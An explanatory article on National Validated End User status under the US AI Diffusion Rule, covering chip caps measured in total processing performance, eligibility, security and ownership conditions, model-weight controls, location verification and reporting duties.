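# National Validated End User status under the US AI Diffusion Rule

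## What the status was and the rule that created it

National Validated End User (NVEU) status was an advance approval from the US government for a company that wanted to install advanced AI chips in a data centre abroad. Each approval covered one company in one country. The holder could have imported chips outside that country's cap, and in return would have accepted conditions on security, ownership and reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, created the status in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026.

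BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created NVEU status. The status mainly offered relief from restrictions that the same rule imposed.

### Export licences and validated end users

A seller needs a licence from BIS before shipping an export-controlled product to any destination the control covers. The application describes the product, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS reviews it with other departments. BIS also publishes in advance how it is inclined to decide. A "presumption of approval" means the applicant can expect a licence unless there is a problem with the case, while a "presumption of denial" means the applicant can expect a refusal unless there is a good reason to approve. A company that builds a data centre in stages and buys from several suppliers may need a series of licences, and each application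 takes time and could be refused.

A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign buyer that BIS has vetted in advance, so that exporters can ship listed items to it without a licence for each shipment. The End-User Review Committee decides which buyers qualify. According to BIS, Commerce chairs the committee, and State, Defense and Energy are also members. The committee considers the level of technology, the end customers and the buyer's compliance plans, among other things. If it approves a buyer, BIS adds that buyer to a public list in the regulations. The government therefore does its thorough checks once, before approval, and afterwards relies on reports and inspections.

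BIS began the VEU programme in 2007, and the general form of the approval is available only in China and India. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a separate form for data centres on 2 October 2024. BIS had imposed controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and extended them a year later to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Data centre operators in those countries needed licences for the chips, and the Data Center VEU gave them another way to buy if they met security conditions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, were not eligible.

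The AI Diffusion Rule followed three and a half months later and split the data centre approval in two. Universal Validated End User (UVEU) status was a single approval for data centres in many countries, open only to companies headquartered in the United States or a listed close ally. National Validated End User (NVEU) status required a separate approval for each country in which a company wanted to operate.

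### What BIS wanted from the rule

BIS based its earlier chip controls on the view that even small numbers of advanced chips could help certain foreign militaries and intelligence services. The new rule was aimed at large numbers of chips going almost anywhere in the world. BIS reasoned that nobody can train the most advanced AI models without large clusters of advanced chips, so a government that controls where the clusters go and where the finished models are stored can partly control who gets the technology. BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips.

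BIS also accepted that overly strict export controls would do damage. American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and foreign companies might find uses for AI that American ones would miss. The outgoing Biden White House made the commercial case more bluntly in a fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails."

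These aims conflict, because a foreign buyer who cannot get American chips has every reason to look for non-American ones. BIS capped ordinary sales but exempted companies from the cap if they submitted to vetting. It said it expected the caps to encourage companies to qualify for validated status.

### A worldwide licence and three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, including Canada and Britain. "Advanced chips" here means chips at or above the performance set in export classification 3A090.a, and the computers that contain them (classification 4A090.a). BIS then lifted most of the burden for some countries and kept it for others. Lawyers called the resulting groups "tiers", a word BIS never used for them. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists three.

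Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against the diversion of technology and whose firms were likely to use AI in ways that served the United States and its allies. Companies there could generally keep buying chips without a licence once they had signed a certification about how they would use them. Location alone did not qualify a company for this exception, so a data centre in Germany with an Indian ultimate parent could not use it.

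Tier 3 was Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for them.

All other countries were in Tier 2, including India, Brazil, the Gulf states, Switzerland, Israel, Poland and Portugal. Some of these are formal US allies. The caps applied to this group, and NVEU status was mainly a way around them.

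### Counting computing power

A cap counted in chips would loosen every time a manufacturer released a faster one. BIS therefore set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure it already used to decide which chips to control. The technical notes to classification 3A090 give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI training consists largely of these operations. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each one as two operations on their data sheets. The result is therefore the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest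 result counts. The formula excludes the faster speeds that some data sheets also list, which depend on skipping zeros in the data.

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, and 1,978 × 8 is also 15,824. Dividing any quantity of TPP by 15,824 converts it to H100-equivalents.

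A chip counted as advanced if its TPP was at least 4,800, a little under a third of an H100's. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also counted if its performance density, roughly its TPP per square millimetre, was at least 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could have built a powerful cluster from many small chips, each under the main threshold.

TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory and the speed of the connections between chips, both of which matter a good deal in training. So H100-equivalents are a sound unit for tallying computing power, but a rougher guide to what a cluster can do.

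### Four ways into a Tier 2 country

A data centre operator in a Tier 2 country had four main ways to obtain advanced chips.

| Route | Limit | Counted against the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year (about 1,700 H100s) | No |
| Individual licence | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 (about 50,000 H100s), up to double with a government-to-government assurance | Yes |
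| NVEU status | A separate limit for each company in each country | No |
| UVEU status | A share of the company's worldwide computing power | No |

The small-order exception, License Exception Low Processing Performance, was for quantities that BIS considered well below what the most advanced models require. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a corporate group could not multiply its quota by ordering through subsidiaries. The exporter had to ship without a distributor and get a statement from the buyer that the order would not put the buyer over the annual limit. For shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the exporter also had to notify BIS in advance.

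Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would review applications under a presumption of approval until a country reached its allocation of 790 million TPP, after which its policy was denial. The commonly quoted equivalent of 50,000 chips is about right, since 790,000,000 divided by 15,824 TPP per chip is 49,924. The allocation covered the whole of 2025 to 2027, with no fresh allowance each year, and was the same for every Tier 2 country, so India got as much as Iceland. BIS did not divide it among buyers, so one company with one very large project could have used up a country's entire allocation.

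BIS made it harder to reserve a share without using it. Each application had to include a purchase order or equivalent contract, BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered, and the licence would normally last one year instead of the usual four.

BIS described the allocation as an installed base, meaning all the advanced computing power in place at a given time, but counted it by adding up the chips it had licensed, leaving out everything exported before 2025. A country that already had a large stock of chips would have started from zero, just like a country that had none. BIS also gave two starting dates for the count. The introduction to the rule gave the effective date, 13 January 2025, while BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the web page that accompanied the rule, gave 1 January.

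If a government gave the United States assurances about the safe use of exported chips, BIS could raise its country's allocation by up to 100 per cent, to 1.58 billion TPP, or just under 100,000 H100s. Companies could prompt talks about these assurances by naming the relevant foreign officials in their licence applications. When BIS published the rule, the list of countries that had given assurances was empty.

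The country allocations did not apply to NVEU and UVEU holders. On the same web page, BIS gave the example of a made-up company, ABC. While ABC has no validated status, every chip BIS licenses for it uses up part of the host country's allocation. Once ABC becomes an NVEU, it needs no licence and has its own allocation, which leaves the country's for others. BIS did not say whether chips ABC had already bought under licence would then stop counting against the country's allocation, which would have mattered a lot in a country close to its cap.

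Some chips could also enter under exceptions that were of little help to a data centre. One covered chips that a private company was developing, producing or storing before they went to a customer elsewhere. Another covered products not designed or marketed for data centres, such as a gaming graphics card that crossed the performance threshold.

### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted the weights of the most advanced AI models. These weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training, had never been on the control list. A model produces nothing useful without its weights, and anyone who steals them can copy them and send them around the world in moments.

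BIS assigned export classification 4E091 to the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations. It used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Published weights were exempt, as were versions of a published model that someone had trained further, provided the extra training stayed within 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 per cent of a benchmark amount of training, whichever was higher.

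A further exemption covered any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best openly published model on widely used benchmarks. BIS saw no point in controlling a closed model when an adversary could download a better one. As open models improved, the exemption would therefore have covered more capable closed models without any change to the control's text.

Exports of controlled model weights to companies headquartered outside Tier 1 faced a presumption of denial. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could hold the weights in any country outside Tier 3 if the facility met specified security standards. The definition mattered to an NVEU holder mostly because the holder could not train a model of this class in a Tier 2 country without permission from BIS.

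### Dates

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and took public comments until the same day. Exporters had until 15 January 2026 to comply with three paragraphs of the conditions for validated data centres, which covered baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting.

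Some of the new exceptions and authorisations were available from the start. A notice to exporters, *New BIS License Types C76*, announced codes for declaring shipments under the two new approvals, C76 for UVEU and C77 for NVEU. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's obligations were due to begin, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

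## Choosing between national and universal status, and how many chips each allowed

A company headquartered in Tier 2 could apply only for NVEU status. A Tier 1 company could choose either status, and the better choice depended mainly on how much computing power it already owned, because the NVEU limit was a fixed amount and the UVEU limits were percentages. BIS set out the terms in section 748.15 of the export regulations and in Supplement No. 10, whose numbered guidelines cover both statuses.

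| | NVEU | UVEU |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted headquarters | Any country outside Tier 3 | Tier 1 only |
| Countries covered | One named country outside Tier 3 | All countries outside Tier 3 |
| Approvals needed | One per country | One in total |
| Limit | A fixed amount of TPP per company per country, rising on a schedule | Percentages of the company's own worldwide TPP |
| Decision time | No deadline of its own, only the general one for all VEU candidates | 30 days from receipt of a complete application |
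| New sites | A new approval for each new country | 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new data centre |
| Extra conditions | BIS could add them, depending on the location | BIS could not add them to the original approval |

The End-User Review Committee already had 30 calendar days to decide on any VEU candidate, including NVEU applicants, although BIS promised a 30-day decision only to UVEU applicants. The period started when a complete application went out to the committee's member agencies and paused whenever the committee was waiting for more information. Diplomacy was the more likely cause of delay for an NVEU applicant, since BIS could seek assurances from the host government before granting the status.

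A UVEU holder was also not fully protected against extra conditions. It had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a country it had not mentioned before, and BIS could then impose new conditions.

If one company owned the chips and another ran them, section 748.15 required both to hold the same status. An American cloud company with UVEU status therefore could not have owned chips in India and hired an Indian firm to operate them, because the Indian firm could never have become a UVEU. In the introduction to the rule, BIS said only that both companies needed "a VEU authorization", which would have allowed the Indian firm to have NVEU status instead. The stricter requirement in section 748.15 would probably have applied, because the introduction had no legal force.

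### Who could apply for NVEU status

Under section 748.15, any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside Tier 3 could apply for NVEU status, including one from Britain or Japan. BIS repeated this in its introduction to the rule, adding "certain limitations" that it did not specify. The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes the status as available to Tier 2 companies, which were the obvious users but not the only ones eligible.

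The section also covered companies merely "located" in an eligible country. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would have met that location requirement, but the ownership conditions in Supplement No. 10 would have excluded it.

Under paragraph 12 of the same supplement, a Tier 1 company qualified by meeting the security and other standards, while a Tier 2 company seeking NVEU status also needed an arrangement between its own government and the United States. Under section 748.15, however, BIS "may" seek government assurances, and these were to come from the country where the data centre would be. The two governments are the same for an Indian company building in India, but not for an Emirati company building in Kenya. In the second case, it is unclear whether BIS would have needed a deal with the UAE, Kenya or both.

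Under the stricter reading, no Tier 2 company could have qualified at first, because no government had given assurances when BIS published the rule. The White House fact sheet supports the looser reading. It described the status as open to companies that met the security requirements and were from any country not "of concern", and did not mention a deal between governments as a condition.

BIS did not say whether one company could hold both statuses. Nothing in section 748.15 forbade it, but a UVEU would have gained little by adding an NVEU, because the UVEU percentage limits covered all the advanced chips its corporate group owned, whichever approval the group used to obtain them. A Tier 1 company that wanted the larger NVEU allowance would have had to do without UVEU status.

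### The NVEU limit

BIS published the limit for each quarter through the end of 2027. The TPP figures below are from the regulation, and the last column shows the equivalent number of H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Quarter | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 | 60,000 |
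| 2025, third | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all four | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS evidently started from round numbers of H100s. At 15,825 TPP per chip, every limit comes to an exact multiple of 10,000.

Each quarter's limit applied to the company's total installed base in the country, including chips from earlier quarters. An operator with 80,000 H100-equivalents in place in the third quarter of 2025 had already reached its limit. When the limit rose to 100,000 in the fourth quarter, it could have added only 20,000 more. Chips that the company lost, scrapped, moved elsewhere or resold no longer counted, so it could replace them.

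Chips received by an NVEU did not count against the country allocation, the separate cap on ordinary licences. By the second quarter of 2025 a single NVEU could have had more computing power than BIS would license for a Tier 2 country over three years, and by 2027 more than six times as much. Several NVEUs could also operate in the same country, each with its own full limit. BIS therefore set no ceiling on what a country could receive through NVEUs, although it could refuse any individual application.

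BIS treated a whole corporate group as a single buyer for the small-order exception, but section 748.15 did not say the same for NVEUs. A group might therefore have tried to get a separate allowance for each of several subsidiaries, though BIS could have turned down the second application.

BIS estimated how large a cluster the biggest AI models would need and how fast those clusters would grow, then set the NVEU limit about 12 months, or one generation, behind the leading clusters. The limit for early 2026 therefore implies that BIS expected the leading clusters to have roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, and the limit for early 2027 implies roughly 320,000 in early 2026.

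### A worked example

Suppose an NVEU already had 30,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in one country in the last quarter of 2025. In Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers, a B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP. The calculation is then:

- Limit: 1,582,500,000 TPP
- Already installed: 30,000 × 36,000 = 1,080,000,000 TPP
- Room left: 502,500,000 TPP
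- Further B200s: 502,500,000 ÷ 36,000 = 13,958

In January 2026 the limit would have risen by 316.5 million TPP, enough for almost 8,800 more.

The number of chips an operator could have added depends heavily on the exact chip model. Nvidia also sells the B200 in a system called the GB200, where it runs about a ninth faster and has a TPP of roughly 40,000. An operator with 30,000 of these faster chips could have added only 9,562 more.

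How many chips a company was allowed also depends on when its chips arrived. The term "installed base" suggests that every chip in the building counted, including those from before 2025, and BIS wrote an exemption for those older chips only into the country allocation. But BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that it would count exports against the country allocation from the rule's effective date, "as with" the VEU allocations, which implies that older chips were exempt for NVEUs too. A company that had bought many chips in 2023 and 2024 would have wanted a written answer before it applied.

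### The UVEU limits

A UVEU had no fixed allowance. It had to keep within these percentages of the advanced computing power that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned worldwide:

- no more than 25 per cent outside Tier 1;
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside Tier 1;
- for American companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States.

An American company with a million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have put the rest abroad, with up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries and up to 70,000 (7 per cent) in any one of them. A French company of the same size would have had the same Tier 2 limits but no minimum for France, so it could have kept most of its chips in Norway or Japan. Either company could have put 70,000 chips in each of three Tier 2 countries, leaving 40,000 for all the others.

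The percentage requirements gave companies an incentive to build in Tier 1. For every chip in a given Tier 2 country, a UVEU needed about 13 equally powerful chips elsewhere. Gibson Dunn said the export regulations had never before included a requirement about where a company keeps its computing power.

The total included only chips that the group owned. An AI developer that rented most of its computing power from a cloud company would have had a small total, and so a small allowance abroad.

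### Which status allowed more chips

For a single Tier 2 country, the two limits were equal when 7 per cent of the company's worldwide total matched the NVEU figure. For the 2027 limit:

5,064,000,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 72.3 billion TPP, or about 4.6 million H100-equivalents

A company below that threshold could have put more chips in one country as an NVEU. The threshold started much lower, at about 9 billion TPP (571,000 H100-equivalents) in the first quarter of 2025, and rose to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year.

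The White House expected 7 per cent of a company's chips to come to "hundreds of thousands of chips". Even 200,000 would imply a worldwide total of almost three million, so it clearly had the largest cloud companies in mind. A European cloud company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have put 7,000 in a Tier 2 country as a UVEU, compared with 40,000 immediately and 100,000 by the end of 2025 as an NVEU.

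NVEU status also had no overall limit across countries and no minimum share at home. As the rule was worded, even an American company could have avoided the 50 per cent requirement by giving up UVEU status and applying country by country. BIS might well have objected, and it could add conditions to each approval.

UVEU status was better for a company that wanted modest sites in many countries, because the company could apply once and then expand by giving notice. A company planning one very large site would have considered NVEU status first, unless it already owned millions of chips.

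### What happened as chips got faster

Because BIS set the NVEU limit in TPP, the limit allowed fewer chips as chips became faster. The 2027 limit allowed 320,000 H100s but only about 141,000 B200s, and it would have allowed about 70,000 chips twice as fast as the B200. The White House figure of 320,000 "advanced GPUs" was therefore right only for chips as fast as the H100.

The operator would have lost no computing power by this, and would have had fewer machines to house and connect. But newer chips would not have let it exceed the total performance the schedule allowed. Once it reached the limit, it would have had to retire more than two H100s for each B200 it installed.

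TPP does not measure memory, so an operator at its limit had a reason to prefer chips with more memory relative to their TPP. These could do more useful work within the same allowance, especially when running trained models. Chips below the threshold for advanced chips did not count towards the limit.

A more serious weakness of the schedule was that BIS had to guess three years ahead how fast the leading clusters would grow. NVEUs would fall more than a year behind if the clusters grew faster than BIS expected, and would catch up if they grew more slowly. The limit also stopped rising in 2027. On BIS's own assumptions, the 2027 limit matched the leading clusters of early 2026, so by the last quarter of 2027 it would have been about 21 months behind. BIS planned to review the allocations every year for the period after 2027, but did not commit to raising them.

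The UVEU limits were percentages, so setting them required no forecast. If a company doubled its worldwide computing power, its allowance in every Tier 2 country doubled too. Over time this would have favoured the largest cloud companies, whose limits could keep growing while an NVEU's stayed fixed.

### When an ordinary licence was the better choice

NVEU status came with demanding rules on security, staff and suppliers. Ordinary licences and the small-order exception did not automatically impose these rules, so a Tier 2 operator with modest plans had good reason not to apply for NVEU status.

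The smallest buyers needed no approval. A company that used the small-order exception in full in 2025, 2026 and 2027 could have acquired about 5,100 H100-equivalents without a licence.

A licence was much less work than qualifying as an NVEU. It made sense for a company that wanted a single larger order and did not expect to expand, in a country with most of its allocation left. An order for 5,000 H100s would have used about a tenth of the allocation.

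The licence was poorly suited to a project built in stages, because other buyers could have used up the country's allocation before the last stage. Without NVEU status, an operator would have taken a considerable risk if it planned to grow past about 10,000 or 20,000 H100-equivalents or shared a country with other large buyers.

A Tier 1 company building in a Tier 2 country may have had a stronger position. The licensing provision presumed approval for applications from Tier 1 companies and mentioned no cap, according to the text reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. But the next paragraph applied the country allocation to any shipment to a Tier 2 country. A German company's data centre in Brazil would have fallen under both paragraphs, and the provision did not specify which took precedence once Brazil's allocation ran out.

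According to the text in AGORA, being refused NVEU status did not create a new licence requirement for a company or make it ineligible for licences. An operator unsure of qualifying could therefore have ordered its first chips under licence and applied for NVEU status while it waited for them.

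## Applying for the status and keeping it

A company applied for NVEU status by sending documents to BIS's Office of Exporter Services in Washington, or an exporter could apply on a customer's behalf. The requirements were in three supplements to *Part 748*, the part of the export regulations on applications. Supplement No. 8 listed the documents, No. 9 gave the review committee's procedure, and No. 10 contained the conditions a holder had to meet. In May 2026 BIS's list of validated end users still had no data centre operators, so it is unknown how strictly BIS would have applied these conditions.

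### The documents

The application included the company's names and addresses, its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with governments or armed forces. The applicant also listed every controlled item it wanted and explained why the data centre needed it. The list could include much more than chips, because the status covered most controlled goods that a data centre needs.

For each site, the applicant described the physical security, the network, the service providers and the rules on which employees could enter. It also submitted plans for cybersecurity, staff vetting, incident reporting and keeping restricted Chinese equipment out of its supply chain. One plan had to show how much computing power each intended use required, which would have helped BIS spot orders larger than the applicant's business needed.

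BIS required NVEU applicants, but not UVEU applicants, to list the data centre's current and potential customers and to explain how they would verify that the chips had not left the country. Applicants could omit the customer list if the law forbade disclosure or in exceptional circumstances.

Finally, someone with authority to bind the company signed a statement accepting the rules, including inspections by US officials. If the owner of the chips could not meet every condition itself, for example because a landlord employed the guards, it had to name the other companies involved and get written assurances from them.

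The company also had to promptly report any material change to the information, even while BIS was still considering the application.

### Review and the host government's assurances

The End-User Review Committee had to approve an applicant unanimously, so Commerce, State, Defense and Energy could each block an approval. A department that disagreed with the result could take the case to a more senior body, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The US government could also nominate a company for the status, and the company could decline.

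The committee also weighed the applicant's relationships with other companies and its ability to prevent misuse, and could ask for an inspection before deciding. It considered the host country's export controls too, so weak controls there could have counted against a well-run company.

Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that, under the data centre programme of October 2024, the host country had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure". The AI Diffusion Rule left it unclear whether a Tier 2 applicant needed an arrangement between governments, because section 748.15 and paragraph 12 of Supplement No. 10 differed.

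BIS did not specify in either provision what a government had to promise. A company could ask its government to negotiate but could not supply the assurance itself.

### Keeping out military ties and Tier 3 influence

An NVEU, its parents and its subsidiaries could not have ties, including joint research, with "military end users" or military intelligence bodies. BIS took its definition of a military end user from a section of the regulations that restricts exports to certain countries, including China and Russia, but the condition named no countries. Read literally, it would have excluded any company that did research with its own country's army. BIS probably did not intend this, since many large American cloud companies work for the Pentagon.

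The ownership test came from the rules for American contractors that handle classified information. BIS would look for any ownership, control or influence connected with a Tier 3 country, and consider the company's finances, its managers' connections and any history of unauthorised technology transfers. The rule set no fixed percentage below which a Chinese shareholding was acceptable.

A holder also had to report every stake in the company, and every similar debt, held by a Tier 3 company or a party on certain US sanctions and export blacklists. BIS exempted investments below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower, but only in companies whose shares traded mainly on a Tier 1 exchange. For a company worth $10 billion, the threshold was therefore 0.01 per cent. A company listed in Mumbai or Abu Dhabi had no exemption and would have had trouble identifying every small shareholder.

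US rules restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. The investment condition required an NVEU and its parents and subsidiaries to follow those rules as if they were American. If a Gulf sovereign wealth fund owned an NVEU, the fund might have had to change how it invested in China.

The applicant had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in Tier 3. The same applied to equipment and services that the US telecoms regulator lists as security risks, including those of Huawei and ZTE. Many telecoms companies in Tier 2 countries use Huawei equipment in their mobile networks. BIS did not make clear whether such a company would have had to replace that equipment or only keep it out of the data centre.

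### Protecting the site, the chips and the weights

BIS required security consistent with FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the cloud services it uses, and High is the level for its most sensitive unclassified data. BIS added nine further controls, including attempted break-ins to test the building's defences. An outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The assessor had to be recognised by FedRAMP and have already certified a cloud service at the High level.

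Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. Some construction requirements came from the US Defense Department's standard for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence.

The operator also needed hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering, and procedures to prevent seizure of the chips. A company can defend a building against thieves, but it can do little if its own government decides to take the chips. An assurance from that government would have addressed this risk.

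The holder was also responsible for the chips during shipment. It had to agree on a security plan with the supplier, use vetted carriers, document who had custody at each stage and inspect the chips on arrival. It had 30 days to report a theft, which is long enough for stolen chips to be running in another country. At the end of the chips' life, the holder had to dispose of them in a way that BIS could verify.

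Anyone with unescorted access to the data centre needed vetting. BIS wanted operators to exclude people who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service, or for a party on certain US blacklists. People who had worked for private companies headquartered in Tier 3 needed extra checks, but the rule did not exclude them. The test was based on employment history, so it did not automatically bar Chinese citizens. It had no time limit, so it might have excluded an engineer who had done compulsory military service in Russia 20 years earlier.

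An applicant only had to certify that it would meet the FedRAMP High standard by 15 January 2026, so a company approved in early 2025 could have installed up to 100,000 H100-equivalents before meeting the standard.

### What the holder could do with the chips

An NVEU could not train a model with controlled weights outside Tier 1 without BIS's permission. It also could not rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside Tier 1, wherever the chips were. Both restrictions covered the whole corporate group.

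The NVEU chip limits would not have prevented this kind of training. Suppose an operator had 100,000 H100s and used 40 per cent of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run. It would have reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the starting point for the weight controls, in about a month:

- Operations per second: 100,000 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>
- Time needed: 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

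BIS was therefore relying on the operator's promise, backed by usage logs and inspections.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, was allowed up to 25 per cent of the original training operations. For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the limit was 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, had no such limit. BIS would restrict inference abroad only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on data centres in the United States.

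The storage condition removed much of the value of these permissions for Tier 2 companies. An NVEU could keep controlled model weights at a site outside Tier 1 only if a company headquartered in Tier 1 owned or operated the site. An Indian company running its own data centre in India could not store the weights there, so it could not run or fine-tune the models there either. It could have offered open models and less advanced closed ones, but customers who wanted the most advanced closed models would have had to connect to a data centre that could lawfully hold the weights.

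A Tier 1 company with NVEU status could store the weights in a Tier 2 country, but had to keep them on dedicated devices and limit how quickly data could leave. If someone could extract a whole model through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow set of functions. For a model with one terabyte of weights, this rule applied to any connection that carried more than about 63 kilobytes per second (10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds). That is slow by data centre standards, so the rule would have covered most connections.

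The holder also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for weapons of mass destruction, for the armed forces of Tier 3 countries, or for censorship and unlawful surveillance. This would have been difficult for a cloud company, whose customers run their own software. Usage logs would have helped, but a company cannot always tell from them what a program is for.

None of the conditions prevented a company from deliberately publishing a model's weights. BIS did not explain how this exemption applied to a model still in training that its developer intended to publish.

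### Checking that the chips had not left the country

BIS suggested measuring "ping times to nearby secure servers" as one way to show that chips were still in the approved country. A ping is a short message that one machine sends to another to see how quickly it replies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains how this can work for AI chips. Each advanced chip has a unique cryptographic key. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip proves its identity in its reply, and the server measures the delay.

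Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal had at most 1 millisecond to travel in each direction:

200 km per millisecond × 1 millisecond = 200 km

The chip is therefore within about 200 km of the server. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delay. A slow reply shows much less about distance, since the chip could be far away or nearby on a slow connection.

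Whether this is precise enough depends on the country. Everything within 200 km of Bengaluru is in India, but a 200 km radius around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Even a reply in 0.2 milliseconds would only place the chip within 20 km of the server, roughly the distance from central Singapore to the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. Using several servers narrows the area, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's precision as relatively low. The method would have been precise enough to show that a chip in Singapore had not gone to China.

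The method is harder to fool than GPS or internet addresses, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). But Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use unusually fast private connections to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take control of one of the servers. Fast connections are mainly a problem if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. Even a signal travelling through air covers only about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies in 2 milliseconds must be within 300 km.

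The check also works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it would not have detected a theft during shipping. It cannot show who is using a chip remotely either, so BIS would have had to work that out from customer lists and logs.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. An applicant in early 2025 would probably have had to build its own system or offer BIS some other proof. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would go further than BIS did by requiring location checks for exported advanced chips.

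### Reports and inspections

BIS required two different reports, each twice a year.

| | Report under section 748.15 | Report under Supplement No. 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Due | 15 January and 15 July | 1 February and 1 August |
| Covers | Items received under the status | Advanced chips across the corporate group |
| Main contents | Inventory, dates of receipt, current customers | Purchases, transfers and installations by site; total computing power; losses and resales |

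An operator would therefore have filed four reports a year, in two pairs with deadlines about a fortnight apart. The figures in each pair would not necessarily have matched, because chips bought under an ordinary licence, for example, belonged in the group-wide report but not in the other report. An operator that prepared a single report for both purposes would have broken the rules.

The wording of Supplement No. 10 was also confusing. Read literally, one clause required information on installed chips only for sites in Tier 1, which would have left out the Tier 2 data centres that BIS most wanted to monitor. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the next clause required the group's total computing power everywhere outside Tier 3.

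The holder had to keep records for five years, tell BIS if it stopped meeting any condition, and let officials inspect its records and sites. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chip export controls assume somebody can check how buyers use the chips after the sale, but do not provide a way to do it. NVEU status would have partly filled this gap. Avellar and Grunewald note that validated data centres had to keep inventory logs, which ordinary record-keeping rules do not require. Inspectors could have compared these logs with the machines in the building.

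Inspectors can still be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the men hid the smuggling by setting out non-working copies of servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work. They also note that BIS's small budget and outdated technology make frequent visits to foreign data centres unlikely.

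### Losing the status

The review committee needed a unanimous vote to grant the status but only a majority to withdraw it. BIS could also suspend it or change its terms. A company could lose its status worldwide for a breach in one country, and BIS could refuse it export licences as well.

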